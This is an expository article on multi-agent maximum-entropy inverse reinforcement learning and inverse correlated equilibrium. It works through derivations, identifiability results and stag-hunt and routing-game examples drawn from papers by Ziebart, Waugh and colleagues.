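# Multi-agent maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and reward inference from equilibrium play

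## Inferring rewards from one agent, and what changes with several

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent wants by looking for a reward function that would explain its recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes this function as given and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Researchers use the inverse method when people can perform a task more easily than they can write down what makes a performance good. For example, most drivers could not state how they trade speed against comfort and risk, although they do it on every trip.

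A driver merging onto a motorway speeds up or brakes depending on what she expects the car behind to do, and that car's driver is guessing about her. Much of the evidence about human preferences comes from interactions like this, and treating it as evidence of solitary choice can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what people want. A hunter who settles for a hare may much prefer venison but doubt that anyone will help him bring down a stag. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the rewards of everyone involved from joint demonstrations, which are recorded states and actions of several agents acting in the same environment at the same time.

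Any reward that reproduces the recorded behaviour is enough for imitating it, but predicting behaviour under new conditions requires the rewards that people actually face. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy models, which holds that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to their old behaviour predicts their new behaviour poorly.

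### Matching averages with the least commitment

The single-agent problem is set in a Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees a state $s$, picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

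Looking for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal has two problems. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, and because people make mistakes, there may be no interesting reward under which the demonstrations are exactly optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addressed both at once.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=\theta\cdot\phi$, with unknown weights $\theta$. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway or the number of left turns. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, so that its return is $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$ (ignoring discounting for now), and let $\tilde f$ be the average of those totals over the demonstrations. The aim is to find a probability distribution over trajectories whose expected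 feature totals equal $\tilde f$. Since return is linear in the features, any such distribution has an expected return equal to the average return of the demonstrations, whatever the true weights are.

Many distributions pass this test. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one with the largest entropy $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, which favours no trajectory beyond what the feature averages require. To find it, attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the feature constraint and a multiplier $\kappa$ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, then differentiate with respect to each $P(\tau)$:

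$$-\log P(\tau)-1+\theta\cdot f(\tau)+\kappa=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. The multipliers came in as bookkeeping for the constraint, and they end up in the place where reward weights belong. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e$. Mistakes are unlikely but possible.

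The same formula can serve as an ordinary statistical model, with $\theta$ chosen to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood is $L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f],$$

demonstrated features minus predicted features. If the drivers used motorways more than the current weights predict, the weight on motorways goes up. At the maximum the difference is zero, which is the matching constraint again, and because $L$ is concave there are no false peaks on the way.

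Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 77.7% for the best other reward-learning method. So most of the improvement over the fastest-route model came from learning a reward, and the maximum-entropy form added about one percentage point. The model used one set of weights for all destinations, which is a mild kind of transfer. Its features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and turns but not other traffic, so it treated each taxi as if it were alone on the road.

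### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

The derivation above works when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, a trajectory's probability depends on both the agent's choices and chance. The 2008 paper handled this by multiplying the exponential by the transition probabilities, assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the resulting model treats the agent as risk-seeking.

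For example, suppose an agent can take 0 for certain or gamble on an even chance of +4 or −6, which is worth −1 on average. Under the trajectory formula, the safe option has weight $e^0=1$ and the gamble has weight $\tfrac12e^{4}+\tfrac12e^{-6}\approx27.3$, so the model predicts gambling about 96% of the time. It treats the good outcome as if the agent could choose it for a small penalty in reward. An analyst fitting this model to a cautious person would have to distort the rewards to account for the caution.

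Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing the entropy. Causal entropy counts the uncertainty of each action given only the information available when the agent chose it:

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

(The discounted form is the one Gleave and Toyer use.) Randomness in the environment no longer earns any credit. Maximising this quantity subject to the same feature constraint yields a policy that solves a softened version of the Bellman equations, the recursion that defines optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. With a rationality parameter $\lambda$ for how sharply choice follows reward, the equations are

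$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a],\qquad V(s)=\frac1\lambda\log\sum_a e^{\lambda Q(s,a)},$$

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{\lambda\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

$Q$ is the value of taking an action now and following the soft policy afterwards, and $V$ is the value of being in a state. The log-sum-exp in $V$ is a smoothed maximum. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, it becomes the ordinary maximum and the agent never errs, while at $\lambda=0$ the agent chooses at random. In the gamble above, with $\lambda=1$, the weights are now $e^0$ and $e^{-1}$, and the predicted rate of gambling falls to about 27%. Ziebart and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and let the size of $\theta$ play the same role, while Cao and colleagues use $\lambda$ for a temperature, the inverse of $\lambda$ here.

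Fitting the weights starts with a guess at $\theta$. Each iteration solves the soft Bellman equations backwards from the final step, runs the resulting policy forwards to get its expected features, and moves $\theta$ in the direction of demonstrated minus predicted features. The gradient has the same form as before because, as Gleave and Toyer show, with $\lambda=1$ the log-likelihood is, up to a constant, the demonstrations' average return under $\theta$ minus the soft value of the starting state, so $V$ plays the role of $\log Z$. Strictly, this requires the demonstrations' transition frequencies to match the true dynamics, which they do only approximately in a finite sample. Treating the method as maximum likelihood also lets researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The feature-matching justification then no longer applies, although Gleave and Toyer report that the method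 still seems to work well in practice.

Ziebart and colleagues give another argument for the causal version in the 2010 paper. They prove that, among all predictors that use only past information, it has the smallest worst-case log-loss over the behaviours consistent with the feature averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to populations so large that each agent responds to the crowd's average behaviour.

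### How much of the reward the behaviour determines

Suppose the data are unlimited, so that the policy is known exactly, and that $\lambda$ and the dynamics are known too. Take the simplest case, a single choice between actions $a$ and $b$ with nothing afterwards. The soft choice rule gives one equation:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\lambda\,[r(a)-r(b)].$$

If the agent picks $a$ 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and with $\lambda=1$ the reward for $a$ exceeds the reward for $b$ by 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit, and so do 5 and 4. The agent's choices determine the two rewards up to a constant added to both, which doesn't affect the choice between these actions. Inferring the difference requires knowing $\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$, the same 73% implies a difference of one half, because behaviour depends on $\lambda$ and the scale of the reward only through their product.

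When choices have consequences, the log-odds determine differences in $Q$, and $Q$ blends the immediate reward with the value of where the action leads. A driver who moves to the left lane may like that lane or may want the exit beyond it. Cao and colleagues give the exact extent of the resulting ambiguity. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

$$r(s,a)=\frac1\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a],$$

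and they prove that every choice of the function $v$ yields a reward that produces the observed policy, with $v$ as its value function. Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free, one per state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) characterised this freedom in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They showed that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, doesn't change which policies are optimal. This is called potential-based shaping. Along a trajectory these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, so all trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount. They also showed that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without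 further assumptions about the environment. For the soft agent with known $\lambda$, even rescaling is ruled out, since doubling the rewards would double the log-odds. One agent's behaviour therefore identifies its reward up to potential-based shaping.

That statement depends on a few conditions. Behaviour carries no information about situations that never arise, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes to the reward in those situations as a freedom separate from shaping. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when a safety constraint is binding, an agent's behaviour no longer identifies the reward even up to shaping. For example, someone driving at exactly the speed limit might like speed a little or a great deal.

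A second environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent has the same reward under two discount rates, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, its two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

### Markov games and the three equilibria

With several agents, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov game, in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions. Agent $i$ has its own reward $r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ and its own policy. An agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so an equilibrium concept has to replace optimality (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019, *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The simplest Markov games have one state and one round. A standard example is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose stag or hare. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player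 2's.

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A deviation is a rule for changing one agent's action while the others keep theirs, such as "play hare whenever you were going to play stag". Regret is what the agent would gain by it. If $\sigma$ is the distribution over joint actions and $\delta$ the deviation, agent $i$'s regret in a one-shot game is

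$$\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,\big[r_i(\delta(a_i),a_{-i})-r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. When player 1 hunts stag and player 2 hunts hare, player 1's regret for not having switched to hare is 2, and player 2's regret for not having switched to stag is 1. In a Markov game with many steps, expected returns take the place of one-shot payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The stag hunt has three. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium because a player who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, and both hunting hare is one because a player who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0. In the third, both players randomize. If a player's partner hunts stag with probability $q$, the player earns $4q$ on average by hunting stag and $3q+2(1-q)=2+q$ by hunting hare, so the advantage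 of hunting stag is $3q-2$. This is zero at $q=2/3$, so when both players hunt stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each averages about 2.67.

In a correlated equilibrium, agents' actions need not be independent. A device draws a joint action and recommends to each agent its part, and no agent gains by departing from the recommendation. Suppose both hunters watch the same coin and hunt stag on heads and hare on tails. A hunter who sees heads knows the other is hunting stag and does best to join, and the same reasoning holds for hare on tails. Half the time both hunt stag, and half the time both hunt hare, which no pair of independent strategies can produce. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Yu and colleagues note that many adaptive, decentralised methods of play converge to correlated equilibria but need not reach a Nash equilibrium,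 which is one reason to expect correlated equilibria in data.

Both concepts assume that agents never take an inferior action on purpose or by accident. That is awkward for inference from people, since a single slip in the record has probability zero under a strict equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in the 1990s, brings in the same soft choice as the maximum-entropy model. Each agent randomises independently and picks an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\times\text{its expected return})$, given how the others play. The others do likewise, so the probabilities have to solve all the agents' equations at once. In a one-shot game this is the single-agent rule with expected payoffs in place of $Q$. Over several steps the two come apart somewhat, because the soft $Q$ includes a bonus for the entropy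 of later choices and expected return does not. (Yu and colleagues propose a further concept, logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, in which agents take turns resampling their actions.)

### Treating the other agents as part of the environment

The single-agent method can be applied unchanged to each agent in turn if the other agents' policies are held fixed. From agent $i$'s point of view, the others' actions are then a source of randomness, and averaging over them gives a Markov decision process with its own transition probabilities and rewards. The recovered reward depends on the others' policies, so this approach is sound only as long as those policies stay the same.

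Suppose player 1 in the stag hunt chooses by softmax with $\lambda=1$, and her partner hunts stag 90% of the time. Stag is then worth 3.6 to her on average and hare 2.9, so she hunts stag about 67% of the time. The single-agent method correctly infers that stag is worth 0.7 more than hare. If her partner instead hunts stag only half the time, the averages become 2.0 for stag and 2.5 for hare, and she hunts stag about 38% of the time, but the inferred reward difference of 0.7 still predicts 67%.

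Letting the learned reward depend on the partner's action does not help by itself. A reward of 3.6 for stag and 2.9 for hare, whatever the partner does, fits the original data exactly as well as the true payoffs do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for single agents whose reward depends on the next state. For any change of dynamics, and any choice of average rewards where the dynamics differ, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and has those averages under the new dynamics. A change in the other agents is such a change of dynamics, with the partner's action here corresponding to the next state.

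The other agents may also change their behavior because something happens to the agent under study. Suppose both players start at hare, this time as sharp best-responders, and someone pays player 1 a bonus of 3 whenever she hunts stag. Stag is now better for her whatever player 2 does, so she switches. Player 2's payoffs haven't changed, but his best reply is now to join her, which gives him 4 instead of the 3 he gets from hare. A model of player 2 that treats player 1's behavior as fixed would predict that he keeps hunting hare.

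Ziebart and colleagues encountered this difficulty in the 2010 paper when they applied causal entropy to games in which agents take turns. If everyone else's policy is known, learning one agent's reward reduces to the single-agent problem, but in practice the analyst doesn't know those policies. Maximising the joint causal entropy of all the agents also fails, because the feature constraints then contain products of different agents' policies, which makes the problem non-convex unless all the agents share one reward. They instead cycled through the agents repeatedly, fitting each one while holding the current estimates of the others fixed, with no guarantee of reaching the best solution.

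They tested it on a simulated pursuit game with three agents on a four-by-four grid, each attracted to or repelled by each of the others. Under certain rewards, an evader would help its pursuer corner a second, more attractive evader so that it would be spared. An analyst looking at the first evader alone would struggle to explain those moves. Across six settings, the method predicted held-out actions consistently better than a maximum-entropy model with the risk-seeking flaw described above. But the held-out actions came from the same agents following the same policies as in training, so the test doesn't show how well the learned rewards would predict play if one of the agents changed.

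## Inverse correlated equilibrium in one-shot games

When Ziebart and colleagues applied causal entropy to several agents at once, the problem became non-convex because it contained products of the agents' separate policies. Correlated equilibrium avoids those products because it is a single distribution over joint actions. For given rewards, the condition that no agent gains by deviating is a set of linear inequalities in that distribution. Maximising entropy subject to those inequalities is a convex problem, which standard methods can solve.

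### When the analyst already knows the rewards

Suppose first that the payoffs are public and the analyst only wants to predict play. In the stag hunt, let $p_{SH}$ be the probability that player 1 hunts stag while player 2 hunts hare, and define $p_{SS}$, $p_{HS}$ and $p_{HH}$ similarly. If player 1 switches to hare whenever the device recommends stag, she loses 1 when player 2 hunts stag and gains 2 when he hunts hare, so equilibrium requires $2p_{SH}\le p_{SS}$. If she switches to stag whenever the device recommends hare, she gains 1 when he hunts stag and loses 2 when he hunts hare, so equilibrium also requires $p_{HS}\le 2p_{HH}$. Player 2 faces the same two conditions with the roles exchanged.

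Many distributions satisfy all four inequalities, including both players always hunting stag, both always hunting hare, the shared coin, the mixed Nash equilibrium and any average of these. So even knowing the rewards perfectly isn't enough to determine what the players will do.

Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, proposed selecting the correlated equilibrium with the largest entropy. Let $G_\delta(a)$ be the payoff that a player would gain from deviation $\delta$ when the device draws joint action $a$. They show that the selected equilibrium has the form

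$$\sigma(a)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_\delta\mu_\delta\,G_\delta(a)\Big),\qquad \mu_\delta\ge 0,$$

at least in games where some correlated equilibrium gives every joint action a positive probability. Joint actions that would tempt somebody to deviate become less likely. The multiplier $\mu_\delta$ is positive only if the player is exactly indifferent about the deviation, and it is zero if the player strictly prefers to obey.

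Ortiz and colleagues don't work out the stag hunt, but it is easy to do by hand. Giving each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter violates $2p_{SH}\le p_{SS}$, so each player needs a multiplier $\mu$ on the switch from stag to hare. The other switch turns out not to need one. When both hunt stag, the switch costs each player 1, which gives that outcome a weight of $e^{2\mu}$. At a mismatch, the lone stag hunter would gain 2, so the weight is $e^{-2\mu}$. When both hunt hare, nobody has a stag recommendation to depart from, and the weight is 1. Indifference requires $p_{SS}=2p_{SH}$, so $e^{4\mu}=2$ and $\mu\approx0.17$. Normalising the weights gives

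$$p_{SS}\approx0.37,\qquad p_{HH}\approx0.26,\qquad p_{SH}=p_{HS}\approx0.18.$$

When a player is told to hunt stag, her partner also hunts stag two times in three, which makes her exactly indifferent between stag and hare. When she is told to hunt hare, her partner hunts stag about 41% of the time. Since these probabilities differ, the players' actions are correlated, and this correlated equilibrium isn't a Nash equilibrium. Ortiz and colleagues note that in many classic toy games the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium does coincide with a Nash equilibrium. Each player earns about 2.55 on average, compared with 2.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 4 if both always hunt stag.

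It isn't obvious why anyone would play this equilibrium. Ortiz and colleagues offer one explanation, in which players agree on a joint strategy but each wants to stay hard to predict. No player can make its own action harder to guess from the others' actions by moving to a different correlated equilibrium that leaves the others' joint behaviour unchanged. They give two algorithms that are guaranteed to reach this equilibrium by raising the multiplier on any deviation with positive regret and lowering it where regret is negative, and they interpret the process as negotiation before play. But when they simulated ordinary no-regret learners, which adjust to their own past regrets, play didn't seem to settle on any particular correlated equilibrium.

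The better defence is as a cautious prediction for someone who knows that play is a correlated equilibrium and knows nothing about which one. (*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* carries this idea over to games with many steps.)

### Low regret under every possible reward

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) studies the inverse problem, in which the analyst sees the play but not the rewards. It assumes that player $i$'s payoff from joint action $a$ is a weighted sum of known features, $u_i(a)=\theta\cdot\phi_i(a)$. For a commuter, the features might be travel time, distance and fuel use. This form can also represent players with different tastes if each has a separate block of features.

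A deviation now changes a whole vector of features. Write

$$g_\delta(a)=\phi_i(\delta(a_i),a_{-i})-\phi_i(a),$$

and let $g_\delta(\sigma)$ be its average when joint actions come from $\sigma$. Taking the back road instead of the motorway might mean four more minutes and half a litre less fuel. The regret for not having done so is $\theta\cdot g_\delta(\sigma)$, which could be positive for a miser and negative for someone in a hurry. The analyst can estimate the vector from the data without knowing which kind of driver is at the wheel.

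Let $\tilde\sigma$ be the observed frequencies of joint actions and $\hat\sigma$ the prediction. If the analyst knew the true weights, it would be reasonable to require the prediction to have no more regret than the demonstrations. Since the weights are unknown, Waugh and colleagues require this for all of them:

$$\max_\delta\ \theta\cdot g_\delta(\hat\sigma)\ \le\ \max_\delta\ \theta\cdot g_\delta(\tilde\sigma)\qquad\text{for every }\theta.$$

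They call this strong rationality. They justify it by arguing that if the inequality fails for some weight vector, the players might have exactly those weights, and would then have less reason to deviate from their real behaviour than from the predicted behaviour.

The zero reward is a problem for single-agent methods but not here, because it makes both sides of the inequality zero and the other weight vectors still constrain the prediction. The demonstrators also don't have to be in equilibrium. If their regret under their true weights is 0.3, the prediction's regret under those weights may be as high as 0.3. However, the condition also applies to weights that nobody holds, such as a preference for traffic jams, so it can rule out predictions that would be sensible for real people.

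The direct formulation of strong rationality is awkward to compute with. It contains products of two unknowns, $\theta$ and $\hat\sigma$, so a search over both is non-convex. It also requires checking infinitely many weight vectors.

The way around this is geometric. Plot the vectors $g_{\delta'}(\tilde\sigma)$ for all the deviations in the demonstrations, and draw the smallest convex shape that contains them. Now take the vector $g_\delta(\hat\sigma)$ for one deviation from the prediction. If it lies inside the shape, it is a weighted average of the demonstrated vectors. An average can't exceed the largest of the things averaged, so under any $\theta$ the predicted regret is no larger than the largest demonstrated regret. If it lies outside, some plane separates it from the shape, and the direction perpendicular to that plane is a weight vector under which the prediction has more regret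 than the demonstrations do. So strong rationality holds exactly when, for every deviation $\delta$,

$$g_\delta(\hat\sigma)=\sum_{\delta'}\eta_{\delta\delta'}\,g_{\delta'}(\tilde\sigma),\qquad \eta_{\delta\delta'}\ge0,\qquad \sum_{\delta'}\eta_{\delta\delta'}=1.$$

Waugh and colleagues prove the equivalence with linear-programming duality. The conditions no longer involve $\theta$ and are linear in the remaining unknowns, $\hat\sigma$ and the averaging weights $\eta$. They call the resulting set the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. It resembles the set of correlated equilibria, with observed behaviour in place of the rewards.

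The averaging lets the prediction differ somewhat from the data. In an earlier workshop paper, *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell first tried requiring each predicted vector to equal the demonstrated vector for the same deviation. That also guarantees low regret under all weights. But the number of constraints grows with the number of players, the square of the number of actions and the number of features, and in a game with few players it can exceed the number of joint actions. The observed distribution may then be the only one that meets all the constraints, in which case the method just reproduces the data.

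### The entropy objective and its dual

The polytope always contains the demonstrations and usually infinitely many other distributions. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the largest entropy and call the method MaxEnt ICE.

To solve the problem, attach a vector of multipliers $\theta_\delta$ to the equality for each deviation $\delta$, and a multiplier $\kappa$ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Differentiating with respect to $\hat\sigma(a)$ gives

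$$-\log\hat\sigma(a)-1-\sum_\delta\theta_\delta\cdot g_\delta(a)+\kappa=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\sigma(a)=\frac{\exp\big(-\sum_\delta\theta_\delta\cdot g_\delta(a)\big)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

This is the formula of Ortiz and colleagues with the known payoff gains replaced by weighted feature changes. The averaging weights $\eta$ enter linearly, so the best choice puts all the weight for $\delta$ on whichever demonstrated deviation has the most regret under $\theta_\delta$. Substituting both results back leaves an unconstrained convex function to minimise:

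$$D(\theta)=\sum_\delta\max_{\delta'}\ \theta_\delta\cdot g_{\delta'}(\tilde\sigma)+\log Z(\theta).$$

Its gradient with respect to $\theta_\delta$ is

$$g_{\delta^*}(\tilde\sigma)-g_\delta(\hat\sigma),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the demonstrated deviation with the most regret under the current $\theta_\delta$. (Where several deviations tie, any of them will do.) The single-agent gradient was demonstrated features minus predicted features, and this one is demonstrated regret minus predicted regret, feature by feature. Suppose the model currently predicts outcomes in which switching to the back road would save more fuel than any deviation would have saved in the data. The fuel component of the gradient is negative, a descent step raises the weight on fuel for that switch, and the outcomes in which the switch looks tempting become less likely.

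Each iteration computes the probabilities of all joint actions, finds $\delta^*$ for each deviation and takes a step. The dual has far fewer variables than the original problem. In a game with seven drivers who each choose among four routes, there are 16,384 joint actions but only 84 switches from one route to another. Waugh and colleagues split each multiplier into a positive and a negative part, so with four features the dual has 672 variables, compared with about 30,000 in the original problem. Summing over joint actions still takes the most computation, but they point out that it becomes manageable when each player's payoff depends on only a few other players.

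Among all strongly rational predictions, the maximum-entropy prediction $\hat\sigma$ has the smallest worst-case log-loss if an adversary chooses the true behaviour from the same polytope. Log-loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the true behaviour is $\hat\sigma$, no forecast can have a loss below the entropy of $\hat\sigma$. The loss of $\hat\sigma$ never exceeds this entropy against any other behaviour in the polytope, because otherwise shifting $\hat\sigma$ slightly towards that behaviour would increase the entropy, which is already at its maximum.

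### How much data it needs

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, so estimating the full distribution from frequencies quickly becomes hopeless. MaxEnt ICE uses the data only through the vectors $g_\delta(\tilde\sigma)$. Let $|\Phi|$ be the number of deviations, $K$ the number of features and $\Delta$ the largest amount by which any deviation can change any feature. Waugh and colleagues show that

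$$M\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\Phi|K}{p}$$

observations are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-p$, that the regret in the sample exceeds the regret in the true behaviour by at most $\epsilon\Delta\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ for every $\theta$ at once, where $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The number of deviations appears only inside the logarithm. For the seven drivers, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $p=0.05$, the formula asks for about 1,900 observations, and doubling the number of deviations adds only about 140.

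This is also a reason to use a limited set of deviations. A driver with four routes can switch from one route to another in 12 ways, but there are 256 possible rules for mapping recommended routes to chosen ones. Waugh and colleagues recommend using only the switches, since they capture most of the strategic content and need less data and computation.

### Carrying the prediction into a changed game

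So far the method only smooths behaviour in the game where the analyst observed it. Predicting play in a different game requires an assumption connecting the two. Waugh and colleagues assume that the features mean the same thing in both games, and that for every $\theta$ the regret in the new game is at most some constant times the regret in the old one. The computation is almost unchanged, except that the vectors for deviations in the new game have to be weighted averages of the vectors observed in the old game.

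The stag hunt example in which the fixed-partner model failed shows how this works. Both players hunt hare, and then player 1 starts receiving a bonus of 3 whenever she hunts stag. The only feature is payoff, including any bonus. With the bonus, player 1 gains by switching from hare to stag whatever player 2 does, so any distribution in which she ever hunts hare has positive regret, which the old data rule out. Player 2 then always faces a stag hunter and would regret hunting hare. The only distribution left is the correct one, in which both players hunt stag.

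But the example needs a constant of at least 2. Player 1 would now lose 4 by going back to hare, while the largest loss from any deviation in the old data was 2. These losses matter because strong rationality also applies to a player with a weight of −1 on payoff, who would count them as gains. Analysts don't know the right constant in advance and can't be sure that one exists. Waugh and colleagues therefore let the prediction violate the constraints by an amount $\nu$ and subtract a penalty $C\nu$ from the entropy. The extra regret is then at most $\nu\lVert\theta\rVert_1$. In the dual, the penalty becomes a cap of $C$ on the total size of the weight vectors, so they advise setting $C$ to at least the size of the true weights if the analyst can guess that size.

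### Simulated drivers, laboratory subjects and hotel chains

The main experiment is the routing game with seven drivers and four routes home. Each driver records travel time, distance, fuel used and time spent stopped. The simulated drivers care mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel. Waugh and colleagues computed a correlated equilibrium that nearly maximises the drivers' total welfare, and drew the demonstrations from it.

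They compared MaxEnt ICE with three alternatives: a smoothed table of how often each joint action occurred; a logistic regression that makes an outcome more likely the higher its utility, ignoring anyone's incentive to deviate; and single-agent maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, trained separately for each driver. MaxEnt ICE predicted best when data were scarce, and it came close to its best performance with only 16 observations, about 0.1% of the number of possible outcomes. The frequency table overtook it only after about 10,000 observations. With 16 observations, though, the theoretical bound allows an error as large as the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing.

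They then changed the game in four ways and predicted behaviour without new demonstrations. A table of old frequencies can't be used when the set of outcomes changes, so they compared the method only with logistic regression. They scored both by log-loss, where lower is better.

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | MaxEnt ICE |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
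| Fuel shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

MaxEnt ICE did better in all four games, and its lead was largest when the city built a new highway. Waugh and colleagues report a loss of about 2.7 for the true behaviour and about 6.8 for a uniform guess. The second figure is puzzling, because a uniform guess over 16,384 outcomes should have a loss of 9.7 using natural logarithms. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the two methods than for judging how accurate either is.

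These results show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The simulated drivers follow a correlated equilibrium, and their utilities are linear in the four recorded features. In 2013 the same researchers extended the tests to real decisions. They used one data set from laboratory market-entry games, in which players choose whether to enter a market that pays less as more of them enter, and another on hotel chains in Texas. The results were less one-sided than in the simulation, and logistic regression did as well or better in some comparisons.

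### Losing track of which equilibrium people play

The stag hunt shows how a method based on regret can predict worse than a simpler one. Suppose both players always hunt stag, and the analyst uses payoff as the only feature. The demonstrated regrets are −1 for switching from stag to hare, and 0 for switching from hare to stag, since the players never hunt hare. The polytope therefore contains every distribution whose regrets all lie between −1 and 0. Requiring regrets of at most 0 is the same as requiring a correlated equilibrium, and the lower limit does not change the entropy maximum. So MaxEnt ICE predicts the distribution from the start of this section, in which both players hunt stag only 37% of the time, even though they did so in every demonstration.

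If the players always hunt hare instead, the demonstrated regrets range from −2 to 0 and the prediction is the same. The guarantee on log-loss still holds, but it is weak here because the worst-case loss is 1.34, only slightly below the 1.39 from a uniform prediction over the four outcomes.

Waugh and colleagues got a similar result in the workshop paper, although they didn't present it as a problem. They used the game of chicken, in which two drivers meet at an intersection and each goes straight or stops. Each driver gets -10 for a crash, 1 for going while the other stops, and 0 otherwise. In the demonstrations exactly one driver goes each time, player 1 in 60% of cases and player 2 in the rest. With payoff as the feature, the method predicted a crash about 4% of the time and both drivers stopping about 30% of the time, with the rest split evenly between the two outcomes in which only one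 driver goes. They point out that this is also a correlated equilibrium. But the prediction doesn't reflect that the demonstrated drivers never crash, or that player 1 goes more often than player 2. It is close to the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium of chicken, which an analyst who knew the payoffs could have calculated without the demonstrations.

Regret measures what a player could gain by changing only their own action, so it doesn't reflect how good the outcome is for everyone. If players tend to settle on the equilibrium with the highest total welfare, as the simulated commuters did, the regret constraints may not capture that tendency. In the stag hunt, a logistic regression that predicts an outcome's probability from its total payoff would capture it.

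One remedy is to match average utilities as well, by requiring the prediction to have the same average features as the demonstrations. This is enough in the stag hunt, because an average payoff of 4 is possible only if both players always hunt stag and, under the equilibrium conditions, an average of 2 for each player is possible only if both always hunt hare. Choosing what to match is harder in a changed game, because the analyst doesn't know what the players will earn there.

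More detailed features also help, but they bring back memorisation. If each cell of the stag hunt's payoff table has its own feature, the only strongly rational prediction for players who always hunt stag is that they always do, because any other outcome would create regret under some assignment of values to the cells. The choice of features is therefore the main modelling decision. Adversarial methods try to avoid this choice by learning the reward with a neural network.

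### Getting a reward out

Waugh and colleagues list recovering a reward function among the aims of the 2011 paper, but the dual doesn't produce one. It has a separate weight vector for each deviation, so the seven drivers have 84 vectors. Waugh and colleagues suggest averaging these into a single vector, with more weight on the larger ones, and call the result a natural estimate. None of their theorems bounds how far this estimate can be from the true weights.

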